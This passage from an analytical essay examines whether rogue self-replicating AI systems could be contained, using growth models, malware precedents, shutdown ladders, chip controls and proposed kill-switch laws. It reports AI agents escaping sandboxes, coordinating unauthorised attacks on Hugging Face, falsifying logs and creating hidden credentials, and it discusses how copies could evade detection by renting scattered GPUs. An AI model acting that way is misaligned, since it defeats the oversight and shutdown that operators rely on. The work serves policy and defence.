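The population grows if *b* is greater than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. A copy lasts 1/*d* days on average, so it makes an average of *b*/*d* new copies before someone removes it. The table shows what happens if each copy makes a new one every five days (*b* = 0.2).

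| Average time before removal | *d* | New copies made in that time | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5 | 0.4 | Halves every 2.3 days |
| 5 days | 0.2 | 1 | Stays level |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 2 | Doubles every 7 days |
| 20 days | 0.05 | 4 | Doubles every 4.6 days |
| 176 days | 0.006 | 35 | Doubles every 3.6 days |

Defenders do not have to find every copy at once. If they remove each copy an average of two days after it appears, a population of 1,000 falls to an expected one copy in 23 days, even though the remaining copies keep replicating. If removal takes ten days on average, they can remove thousands of copies and the population will still grow.

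The last two rows correspond roughly to how long intruders currently stay hidden. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intruder had been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. In cases of espionage, and of North Koreans working in IT jobs, the median was 122 days. If defenders removed intruders at a constant rate, these medians would mean averages of about 20 and 176 days.

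These conversions probably make defenders look more effective than they are, because defenders still have to remove an intruder after noticing it. Nearly half of the organisations also first heard about the intrusion from someone outside. But an AI model is harder to hide than most intruders, because it keeps expensive GPUs busy that somebody is paying for. The longest-hidden software that Kutscher describes went unnoticed for nearly 400 days on network equipment such as routers. A router has far too little memory for a capable model, though it might run a harness that gets its instructions from elsewhere.

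The value of *b* is much less certain. Making a copy took under an hour in Palisade's demonstration, but the researchers had chosen the targets and made them easy to break into. Nobody has measured how often an AI agent could find and take over a suitable machine on the real internet.

Luck also matters while there are few copies. With *b* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.1, a single copy's line has a 50% chance of dying out, because people may remove the copy before it replicates. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. The same effort is therefore far more effective early on than a few weeks later.

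Growth must also slow as the system runs out of machines. If *K* machines are suitable and a copy can only spread to one that is still free, the population levels off at *K*(1 − *d*/*b*). With 10,000 suitable machines, *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, it would level off at 5,000. Starting from one copy and doubling every week, the population would reach that level in roughly three months. If owners also fix the weakness that let the copy in, *K* falls, and the population can decline even if nobody removes copies any faster.

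A dormant copy can restart the population after the last running copy is gone. The new population will die out too if defenders still remove copies faster than the system makes them, but they may have stopped trying by then.

### Whether larger groups grow faster

The growth equation assumes that each copy works alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, considered what would happen if agents cooperated and larger groups were better at breaking into computers. They asked this partly because OpenAI's agents had recently used an internal message board to share weaknesses they had found and to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

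In their model, a group of *N* agents makes one joint attempt at a time to gain more machines. The group changes at the rate

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*]

where *τ* is the average length of an attempt, *p*(*N*) is its chance of success, *κ* is the number of agents a success adds for each existing agent, and *μ* is the fraction of agents lost during the attempt. The group grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*. If the chance of success rises with the size of the group, there can be a critical size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer together than alone.

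Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of a group of agents multiplies its chance of failure by 2 to the power −*β*, where *β* measures how much cooperation helps. In their example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. The largest group succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses, so groups of the size tested would die out. With *β* at 0.035, a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow.

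That figure depends heavily on *β*, which nobody has measured for this task. The critical size would be about 13,400 if *β* were half as large and about 86 if it were twice as large. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that present systems are close to a threshold, but they point to a gap in testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16.

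They also assume that the fraction of agents lost stays the same as the group grows. That fraction might well rise, since a larger group gives defenders more to notice. If it rose by a tenth of its starting value for every 100 agents, the group in their example would shrink at any size.

A critical size would also help defenders. Once they pushed the group below it, the remaining agents would not replace their losses, and the group would shrink without anyone having to find every agent.

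### Three precedents

Defenders have already faced this race with worms and botnets (networks of infected machines controlled by a criminal). Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, shows how slow removal can be. Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

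Machines infected with the worm looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses, which cut most of the machines off from the worm's authors. The group made small errors twice in March 2009, which let the worm's authors regain control of some machines. In April they used those machines to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought.

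The worm kept spreading without help from its authors. Late in 2009, eWeek reported many new infections outside the United States, in countries such as Brazil. The number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, probably because Conficker had run out of vulnerable ones, and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. In the growth equation, this means the removal rate exceeded the infection rate by only about 0.0013 per day. At that rate, the number of infected machines would take about 15 years to fall from a million to a thousand.

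Defenders knew exactly how to recognise the Conficker worm, and the infected machines were contacting servers that the defenders ran. Having that signature reverses the first calculation in this section, but somebody still had to clean each machine. Several countries set up national centres to help with this, and Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the centres made infections fall faster. Some internet providers may have judged that an abandoned worm was not worth cleaning up. People would presumably try harder to remove a dangerous AI system, so Conficker is better evidence of what happens when few people care than of what a determined effort could achieve.

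WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, shows how a single shared flaw can let someone stop every copy. It broke out on the morning of 12 May 2017. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2017), describes how he stopped it that afternoon. He noticed that the worm was trying to reach a web address that nobody owned, and he registered it to track infections, as he routinely did with such addresses. He found out later that this had stopped the attack, because each copy tried the address before doing anything else and quit if it got an answer.

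Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), from the company that ran the tracking service, estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the address went live. It reached another two to three million afterwards without encrypting their files. But the company had to keep the address working while attackers repeatedly tried to flood it with traffic. The copies also stayed on infected machines, which stopped looking for new targets after 24 hours but began again when they restarted (Kryptos Logic, 2018). If a machine could not reach the address at that moment, perhaps because of an ordinary network fault, a harmful outbreak could follow. Eighteen months after the attack, the worm had mostly gone from the United States and Britain but was still common elsewhere (Jeffrey, *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*).

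Hutchins had warned that someone could simply remove the check. By 2019 there were more than 12,000 altered versions, according to *The WannaCry hangover* (2019) by the security company Sophos. Sophos analysed 2,725 of them and found that every one got around the check, though almost all were too badly broken to encrypt anything.

A rogue AI system might have no flaw as convenient as WannaCry's. But WannaCry's creators did not intend its flaw to be a global off switch, so a flaw that every copy shares is still worth looking for. Defenders would be wise to assume that such a flaw won't last, particularly if the copies can rewrite their own software.

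The Emotet malware shows that removing software can leave behind people who are able to bring it back. Its operators rented out access to infected machines to other criminals. *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) reports that police forces from eight countries took over at least 700 of its servers in January 2021. According to NetSec.News, they removed the program from the infected devices that April, in an operation led from Germany. This was far quicker than cleaning up Conficker machine by machine.

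Emotet reappeared in November 2021. Its operators set up new servers and used another botnet, TrickBot, to install the program on machines again, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. It did not spread again from a few copies that the police had missed. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) describes a slow recovery, with few machines infected until January 2022. By March, Emotet had infected about a twelfth as many devices as before the police takedown.

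| Software | When | Count | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | October 2009 | More than 7 million | Internet addresses | eWeek |
| Conficker | About six years after it appeared | Nearly 1 million | Machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| WannaCry | Two weeks in May 2017 | 727,000 | Internet addresses | Kryptos Logic |
| WannaCry | March 2018 | 2.7 million | Internet addresses | Kryptos Logic |
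| WannaCry | About November 2018 | More than 500,000 | Computers | Jeffrey |
| Emotet | January 2021 | 1.6 million | Devices | NetSec.News |
| Emotet | November 2021 to March 2022 | 130,000 | Devices | Black Lotus Labs |

These figures are rough, and they count internet addresses rather than machines. One computer may use many addresses in a month, and a whole office may share one. WannaCry's apparent growth between 2017 and 2018 therefore does not show that it infected more machines.

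All three programs infected ordinary Windows computers, which are very common. An AI system that needs a server with large GPUs can run on far fewer machines, and their owners watch them more closely. On the other hand, none of these programs could find a new way in after someone closed the old one.

### Where the Bitcoin comparison works

Yampolskiy's comparison with Bitcoin is right in one respect, because a rogue system consisting of many whole copies might also have no central point of weakness. Bitcoin has no central operator whom a court could order to stop it and no server whose loss would end it. Emotet did have central servers, so the police could act against all its machines together. Air and colleagues write that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left its original machines and begun to replicate.

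But Bitcoin's users run its software by choice, whereas someone who discovers a worm usually wants to get rid of it. Hardly anyone is therefore working to raise the *d* in the growth equation for Bitcoin's software. If police seized one machine, its owner could openly buy another in most countries.

The comparison with Bitcoin works much better for the dormant copies of an open-weight model. Many people have downloaded such models on purpose and have no reason to delete them. To get rid of every copy, a government would have to persuade or force all of these people to delete theirs, including those in other countries, and it would have much the same problem with Bitcoin. A rogue system could also become more like Bitcoin by earning money for its hosts, since some of them would then protect it.

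### Surviving and becoming dangerous

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has worked on this question for several years. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a threat model that METR proposed in July 2023, called "autonomous replication and adaptation". It concerned whether an agent could gather resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. An agent would count even if it paid to use a developer's model instead of stealing its own parameters.

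*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR's work from 2024, treats replication as a change in kind because it could let AI systems operate beyond human control. It also reports that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes about half the time, whereas autonomous replication was thought to require tasks lasting weeks. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of task models can complete at this success rate doubles roughly every four months. If that has held since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the length would have reached about 36 hours, or most of a working week, by December 2026. This is an extrapolation, but the gap has probably narrowed a lot.

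METR studied the question again in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. The companies have since trained stronger models.

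People who expect a later system to survive often imagine it paying for its hardware rather than breaking into it. It could spread its copies over many small, separate groups of GPUs, so that finding one group would not lead searchers to the next. Two H100s, enough for a mid-sized model, rent for about $120 to $190 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. A copy that earned more than that could pay its own rent, and one that earned twice the rent could support a second copy. The growth rate *b* would then depend on the system's ability to make money as well as its skill at hacking. But paying would leave records with banks and suppliers, which would give investigators new places to look.

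Sceptics argue more generally that whatever a rogue system does makes it easier to find. It has to earn money, communicate or attack something, and more copies do more of these things. Suppose the removal rate starts at 0.1 per day and rises by another 0.1 for every 1,000 copies. If the copying rate *b* is 0.2 per day, the population stops growing at 1,000 copies.

Legitimate organisations also have far more hardware. At two GPUs each, those 1,000 copies would occupy 2,000 GPUs, or about one in 10,000 of the data-centre GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped in four years. Defenders could run many more agents to search for the copies than the system could run to avoid being found. Developers would also keep training better models, while the rogue system would fall behind unless it could improve itself with a tiny fraction of their computing power.

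I find this argument convincing about the population's size, but it does not show that the system would die out. In the example, the population levels off at 1,000 copies. If it did less, it would be smaller and harder to find, and it might last for years. A system could survive without ever becoming dangerous.

How many copies an AI system would need to be dangerous depends on the kind of harm and on what each copy can do. To train successors that could rival the leading developers' models, it would probably need an enormous number of GPUs, and people would likely notice. Other kinds of harm require much less computing power. WannaCry, a program that could not adapt, disrupted hospitals across Britain within hours. Conficker infected millions of machines, but its creators mostly used them to sell fake antivirus software.

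The argument from hardware also assumes that legitimate developers keep advancing. If governments paused AI development because it had become too dangerous, a surviving rogue system could ignore the pause, so it would stop falling further behind and might even start to catch up. However, governments that could enforce such a pause could probably also keep most new chips away from the system.

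## Cutting power, network links and chips

Anyone who controls a server can stop the model running on it by ending the program, disconnecting the network or turning off the power. A GPU can't calculate without electricity, however clever the model is. So Tyson's first answer, that the owner could unplug it, works if the model exists only on its owner's machines and somebody acts in time.

Disconnecting the network first is usually better than cutting the power first. The model keeps running but can't send anything out, and investigators can look at what it was doing. Cutting the power wipes the machine's working memory but leaves the parameters on disk as a dormant copy. Either way, the operator may have to act quickly, before the model is copied elsewhere. Sending a model the size of Amazon's Ergo takes 2.4 hours at one gigabit per second, but a large data centre can have a connection a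 hundred times faster, which would take about a minute and a half.

Even an operator who controls the machines a model runs on may not be able to stop it by unplugging one of them. Companies that run large services use software that detects when a machine has failed and restarts its work on another. The operator has to stop the service in the management software or disconnect the whole group of machines. Stopping a model is much harder for people who don't control the machines it runs on.

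### A ladder of six responses

In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked what US authorities could do in that position. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue system. They rank the possible responses, ending with the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | What people do | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
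|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect that something is wrong | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords and access keys | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or keys that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model itself | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
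| 4 | Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the building | Internet carriers, exchanges and the landlord of the data centre | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the electrical grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers outside the US |

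There is already some evidence of problems with the most basic safeguards. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had specially designed these attacks, so the figures don't show how often monitoring fails in everyday use. Colgan and colleagues add that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

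Companies have started selling tools for shutting down AI agents. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That should work well for credentials the company has on record, but it presumably can't block an account that the agent has opened for itself somewhere else.

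To show how several ways of shutting down an AI could fail together, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space in a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or the hardware, so it can't shut the agent down. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's account, so nobody has a complete list to cancel. It also feeds the firm falsified logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

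The agent in this story is only moderately capable and runs in a building that people could find. Colgan and colleagues chose such a case because officials might quickly disregard the law in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They think a power cut would be most useful in this middle range.

A ladder of shutdown measures offers less protection if the AI system can make several of them fail at once. If each of the first five measures failed half the time, independently of the others, all five would fail together only about 3% of the time. But the failures aren't independent if the system is causing them. It might deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues describe simultaneous failure as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

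### Why cutting off the grid might not be enough

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machines, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the machines is difficult because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A rogue system could therefore run in many more places than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and easier to overlook. A server with eight recent GPUs, about the minimum needed to hold Kimi K3, draws roughly 14 kilowatts, about as much as two electric cars charging at home. A utility looking for unusual demand would be very unlikely to notice it.

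Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, because data centres are built to survive blackouts. Batteries take over at once, and generators usually start within a minute or so. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Nearby buildings may have no generators, so cutting power to a district could turn off nearly everything in it except the data centre.

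The network equipment inside usually has backup power too, so the system could keep communicating. In Palisade's demonstration, each copy took 54 minutes to make. At that pace, a day of generator fuel would allow 26 successive copies, though the demonstration's targets were much easier than real ones. Officials could send someone to turn off the generators, but a person who can get inside to do that can also turn off the servers, so cutting grid power then adds little to the fourth rung.

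If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a system shut down is through the courts, and that cutting power from the grid would be a weak fallback at best. They also find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

They assume throughout that the system can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. If it can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they write, pulling the plug is unlikely to work. They add that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. That is true of an agent harness but not of a capable model, so an agent on a small device still depends on a larger machine somewhere that people could unplug.

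### Three options for the whole world

If copies have already spread to many countries, officials would need a way to stop them without knowing which buildings they are running in. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three options that could reach the whole world and that the US might be able to use alone and at short notice. He left out power cuts to individual data centres because they are too local.

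The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons out of molecules in the upper air, and these electrons produce an intense electromagnetic pulse as they move through the Earth's magnetic field. Wires on the ground act as antennas. The standard estimate of the peak field is 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. That could destroy a small component connected to the wire.

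A metal-clad building without windows would reduce the field about tenfold, so the same short wire would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry also help, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Large data centres may therefore be among the better protected targets. Power lines are much more exposed because long wires collect more energy. A dormant copy of the AI on an unplugged drive inside a concrete building would have a good chance of surviving.

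One detonation produces an electromagnetic field above 75% of its peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. These would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. A rogue system that survived the first few would therefore have some warning of the rest.

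People would suffer badly without electricity and communications, which they would also need to fight whatever remained of the AI system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. He prefers cutting power to a data centre or a region when officials know which machines to hit.

His next option is to shut down the internet so that copies can't spread or coordinate. Officials could try to do this in three ways:

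- They could stop networks from finding each other. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, which announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements together, almost everything would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the US, and the government would have to control nearly all of them at the same moment.
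- They could disable the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once saved records had expired. A rogue system could avoid the problem by keeping its own list of numerical addresses.
- They could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Vermeer thinks that disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible.

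If network links were cut, a complete copy of a rogue system on its own server would keep running, but a copy split between distant machines would stop. Most of the machines in Guan and colleagues' worm would stop too.

A shutdown would also hinder the search. Suppose each running copy makes 0.2 new copies a day and people remove 10% of the copies each day, so that their number doubles every week. If losing the internet reduced copying to 0.02 a day and removal to 5%, the population would shrink, but 1,000 copies would take about 230 days to fall to an expected one. (The exact figures are invented, but removal really would be slower if nobody could email the owner of an infected server.)

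Few countries could manage without the internet for that long. Banks, traffic control, emergency services and factories all use it, and Vermeer expects that a shutdown nobody had prepared for would cause massive economic harm. He thinks attacks on routing and domain names may be feasible, at least for a while, but doubts they would stop a very capable system from communicating. Even if they succeeded completely, they would contain the system without removing it.

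Vermeer's last option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. They could be "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, or "hunter/killer AI" that finds copies and deletes them. Either would have to be as good as the rogue system at breaking into computers and establishing itself there. Vermeer thinks anyone facing a rogue AI could probably build such a system, since somebody would already have built a rogue one with the same abilities.

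The defenders' one large advantage would be that they could run their hunters in entire data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever hardware it could get. But requiring human approval may make a hunter too slow, and without that requirement it might get out of control. Vermeer isn't sure that a tool could be both effective enough and controllable enough. The vermin would be cruder, and would take computing power from every other program on the machine, including ones that people need.

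Welchia, a worm released in 2003, is a small precedent for using one self-spreading program to remove another. It deleted a worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Although Welchia was fairly simple and had a helpful purpose, its traffic clogged networks and it did damage on machines whose owners hadn't agreed to run it.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests that officials might combine methods, such as by using hunters first and then restricting the internet to stop surviving copies from spreading. Overall, he thinks existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has spread around the world. He would put more effort into prevention and into agreeing on a coordinated response before a crisis.

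Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also argues for preparing early. He separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing now in resilience that would limit what an AI system could attack.

### Chips that stop by default

Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh authorisation. People could then stop a copy running on such chips without knowing where it was. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a related proposal for "secure, governable" chips, which Axios calls an "ultimate kill switch".

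In such a scheme, each chip could have its own identity and a built-in way to check digital signatures. An issuer would send it a signed message that allows it to run for a certain time. When that time is up, the chip would stop or slow down until it gets another message. A message copied to a different chip wouldn't work, because each message names the chip it is for.

A shorter time limit stops chips sooner but leaves them more vulnerable to faults at the issuer. If authorisations last a week and chips renew them on different days, half of the chips will stop within three and a half days of the issuer's decision, and the rest within a week. With a one-hour limit, they would all stop within an hour, but an hour-long fault at the issuer would also stop every chip in the scheme, including those in hospitals.

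The issuer would be an obvious target. A system that stole the signing key could authorise its own chips, and one that could only disrupt the issuer could still threaten everyone else's chips. If people didn't know which chips to refuse, they would have to stop all of them. That would be extremely expensive, and officials might hesitate for too long.

The scheme would miss every chip made without the mechanism. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every chip made during such a period had the mechanism, older chips would supply about a tenth of the total by its end. The scheme would then help greatly against anyone who needed a large share of the world's computing power, but much less against a system that needed only a few servers, because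 millions of old GPUs would still work.

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They gave controls built into chips their lowest grade for readiness, meaning that even working prototypes were lacking. They gave their highest grade to restrictions that authorities apply at a data centre, since these need no new technology.

### Registers of chips and emergency plans

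If chips don't stop by themselves, people need to know where the chips are. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to track inventories of high-end chips, with the help of location features in the chips. Barnett and colleagues would start with the manufacturers' records of past and future shipments, and check them by inspecting data centres. They think tracking should begin soon because it will get harder as the number of chips grows.

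A chip can prove its location by answering a coded message from a trusted computer as fast as it can. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. The test can show that a chip is not in the country where its owner says it is, or confirm that it hasn't left the region, but it can't give a street address.

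A register would have to list almost every chip to rule out a hidden copy. If authorities lost track of 0.1% of the data-centre GPUs in Guan and colleagues' estimate, the missing GPUs could run roughly 1,000 copies of Kimi K3, at 16 GPUs each. A register also shows who owns a chip but not what is running on it, so it might not reveal a rogue system that rents GPUs from a respectable company.

Barnett and colleagues include a separate list of measures for emergencies:

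- To find the hardware a rogue system is using, investigators could trace its internet addresses or look for text that an AI wrote. Barnett and colleagues warn that this might be effectively impossible.
- To slow the system's spread, cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could check that their customers are real people. Governments could also have experts look for security weaknesses in advance and ask the public not to cooperate with rogue systems.
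- To limit the damage, operators of stock markets, power grids and supply chains could install circuit breakers that stop one failure from causing others.
- As a last resort, authorities could turn off data centres, which is fairly straightforward technically. For a system on many personal computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into cutting parts of the grid, electromagnetic weapons and very widespread cyberweapons, but don't know whether any of these would work.

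The customer checks look particularly useful because they would be cheap compared with the other measures here. Many people expect a rogue system to survive by earning money and renting hardware, and the checks would make both harder. They wouldn't stop it from breaking into machines or hiring a person to pass the checks for it.

Another idea is to make models that run only on specific hardware, so that stolen parameters would be useless elsewhere. That would make the second premise of Argument A false for closed models. But Barnett and colleagues give this idea their lowest readiness grade too, and a developer who wants anyone to be able to download and run a model has no reason to use it.

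| Measure | What it could achieve | Machines it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that need authorisation | Stop copies that nobody has found | Older chips, chips from makers outside the scheme, and ordinary processors |
| Register of chips | Tell authorities where to look | Smuggled or stolen chips, and gaming GPUs if the register covers only data centres |
| Customer checks | Stop a system from renting hardware under a false identity | Machines it breaks into or that a human helper rents |
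| Models tied to hardware | Make stolen parameters useless elsewhere | The approved hardware itself, and any machine running an ordinary open-weight model |
| Emergency closure of data centres | Stop every copy in the buildings closed | Office servers, personal computers and data centres abroad |

Personal computers and gaming GPUs appear repeatedly in the last column. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt such consumer hardware from monitoring unless advanced models have spread widely or dangerous uses need very little computing power. That exemption already looks less safe. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs without a refusal, takes up about 14 GB at half a byte per parameter and would fit on a good gaming GPU. It is far less capable than the best models, but models small enough to run on consumer hardware will keep improving.

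In its *Summary* (2026) of proposals for avoiding extinction, MIRI also uses the term "off switch" more broadly, to mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down unsafe AI systems and projects worldwide. Countries could use it to halt AI development before anyone built a system that might escape. This would be far easier than hunting for a superintelligence afterwards, but countries would have to agree to it before a disaster had happened that might persuade them.

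### What the law would allow

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut down their systems. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also mentions slowing a system down, which is a milder step and might be easier to order when the evidence is uncertain.

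The bill covers systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage would count. Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system or gaining unauthorised access to the model's own parameters would also count, even without deaths or damage on that scale. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so lawyers might argue over whether the exclusion applies to a system that escaped from a test.

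A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's parameters. That makes sense for an investigation, but it would leave a dormant copy, so the shutdown would be incomplete by the strict definition.

The bill would help most in the easy case, where the company controls the servers and officials want to be sure it can and will shut them down. It would do little in the case Colgan and colleagues imagine, because the developer might have to obey an order but doesn't control the agent, and the mid-sized firm that does control it would probably earn too little to be covered. The Secretary could widen the definitions by rule. An order to the developer of an open-weight model would also stop only the copies on the developer's own machines.

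Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a preventive measure that Congress is also considering, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would make developers of the most powerful models submit them for government testing before release. Testing at that stage would come too late for a model that escaped during development, but it might keep a dangerous open-weight model from being published. Both bills will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027.

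Some British members of Parliament want to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give the government a more direct power to close data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Their amendment, which the campaign group ControlAI published, includes powers to "close premises" and "turn off systems". In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a separate amendment, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports.

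The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government's main reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available or were developed elsewhere.

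If a rogue system were running in Britain, ministers could need the power to close the building that houses it. The government is right that no British law can switch off a server in Texas, but every other country could use the same argument to refuse to create such a power. A system with copies in 20 countries can be stopped only if someone in each country has the authority to act, and Britain can grant that authority within its own borders.

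In October, the government proposed a different set of powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Inspectors might discover a problem while a model is still in one building, but they can't stop a model that has already spread.

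## Noticing in time and deciding to act

A switch helps only if somebody notices the problem while the model is still in one place, and somebody with the authority to stop it does so. The time this takes has four parts:

*T* = *t*(detection) + *t*(attribution) + *t*(decision) + *t*(execution)

Someone first has to notice that something is wrong (detection) and find out which system is responsible and who runs it (attribution). Someone then has to decide to stop the system, and others have to carry out that decision. These steps can overlap, since an operator can pause a suspicious program before knowing exactly what it is.

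If nobody removes any copies during this time, one copy becomes e^(*bT*) copies, where *b* is the number of new copies each one makes per day. Doubling the delay therefore squares the number of copies. With *b* at 0.2, one copy becomes about 6 in 9 days, 100 in 23 days and 60,000 in 55 days, if there are enough suitable machines.

Those three periods come from a real incident. No copies spread in that case, but it shows how long a well-resourced company can take to realise what its own agents are doing.

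### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models online. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. Each task gave an agent software with a particular weakness and told it to use that weakness, and no other, to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible.

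The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July, the day after this round of tests began, some of them got onto the internet and started leaving messages for one another on an internal server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

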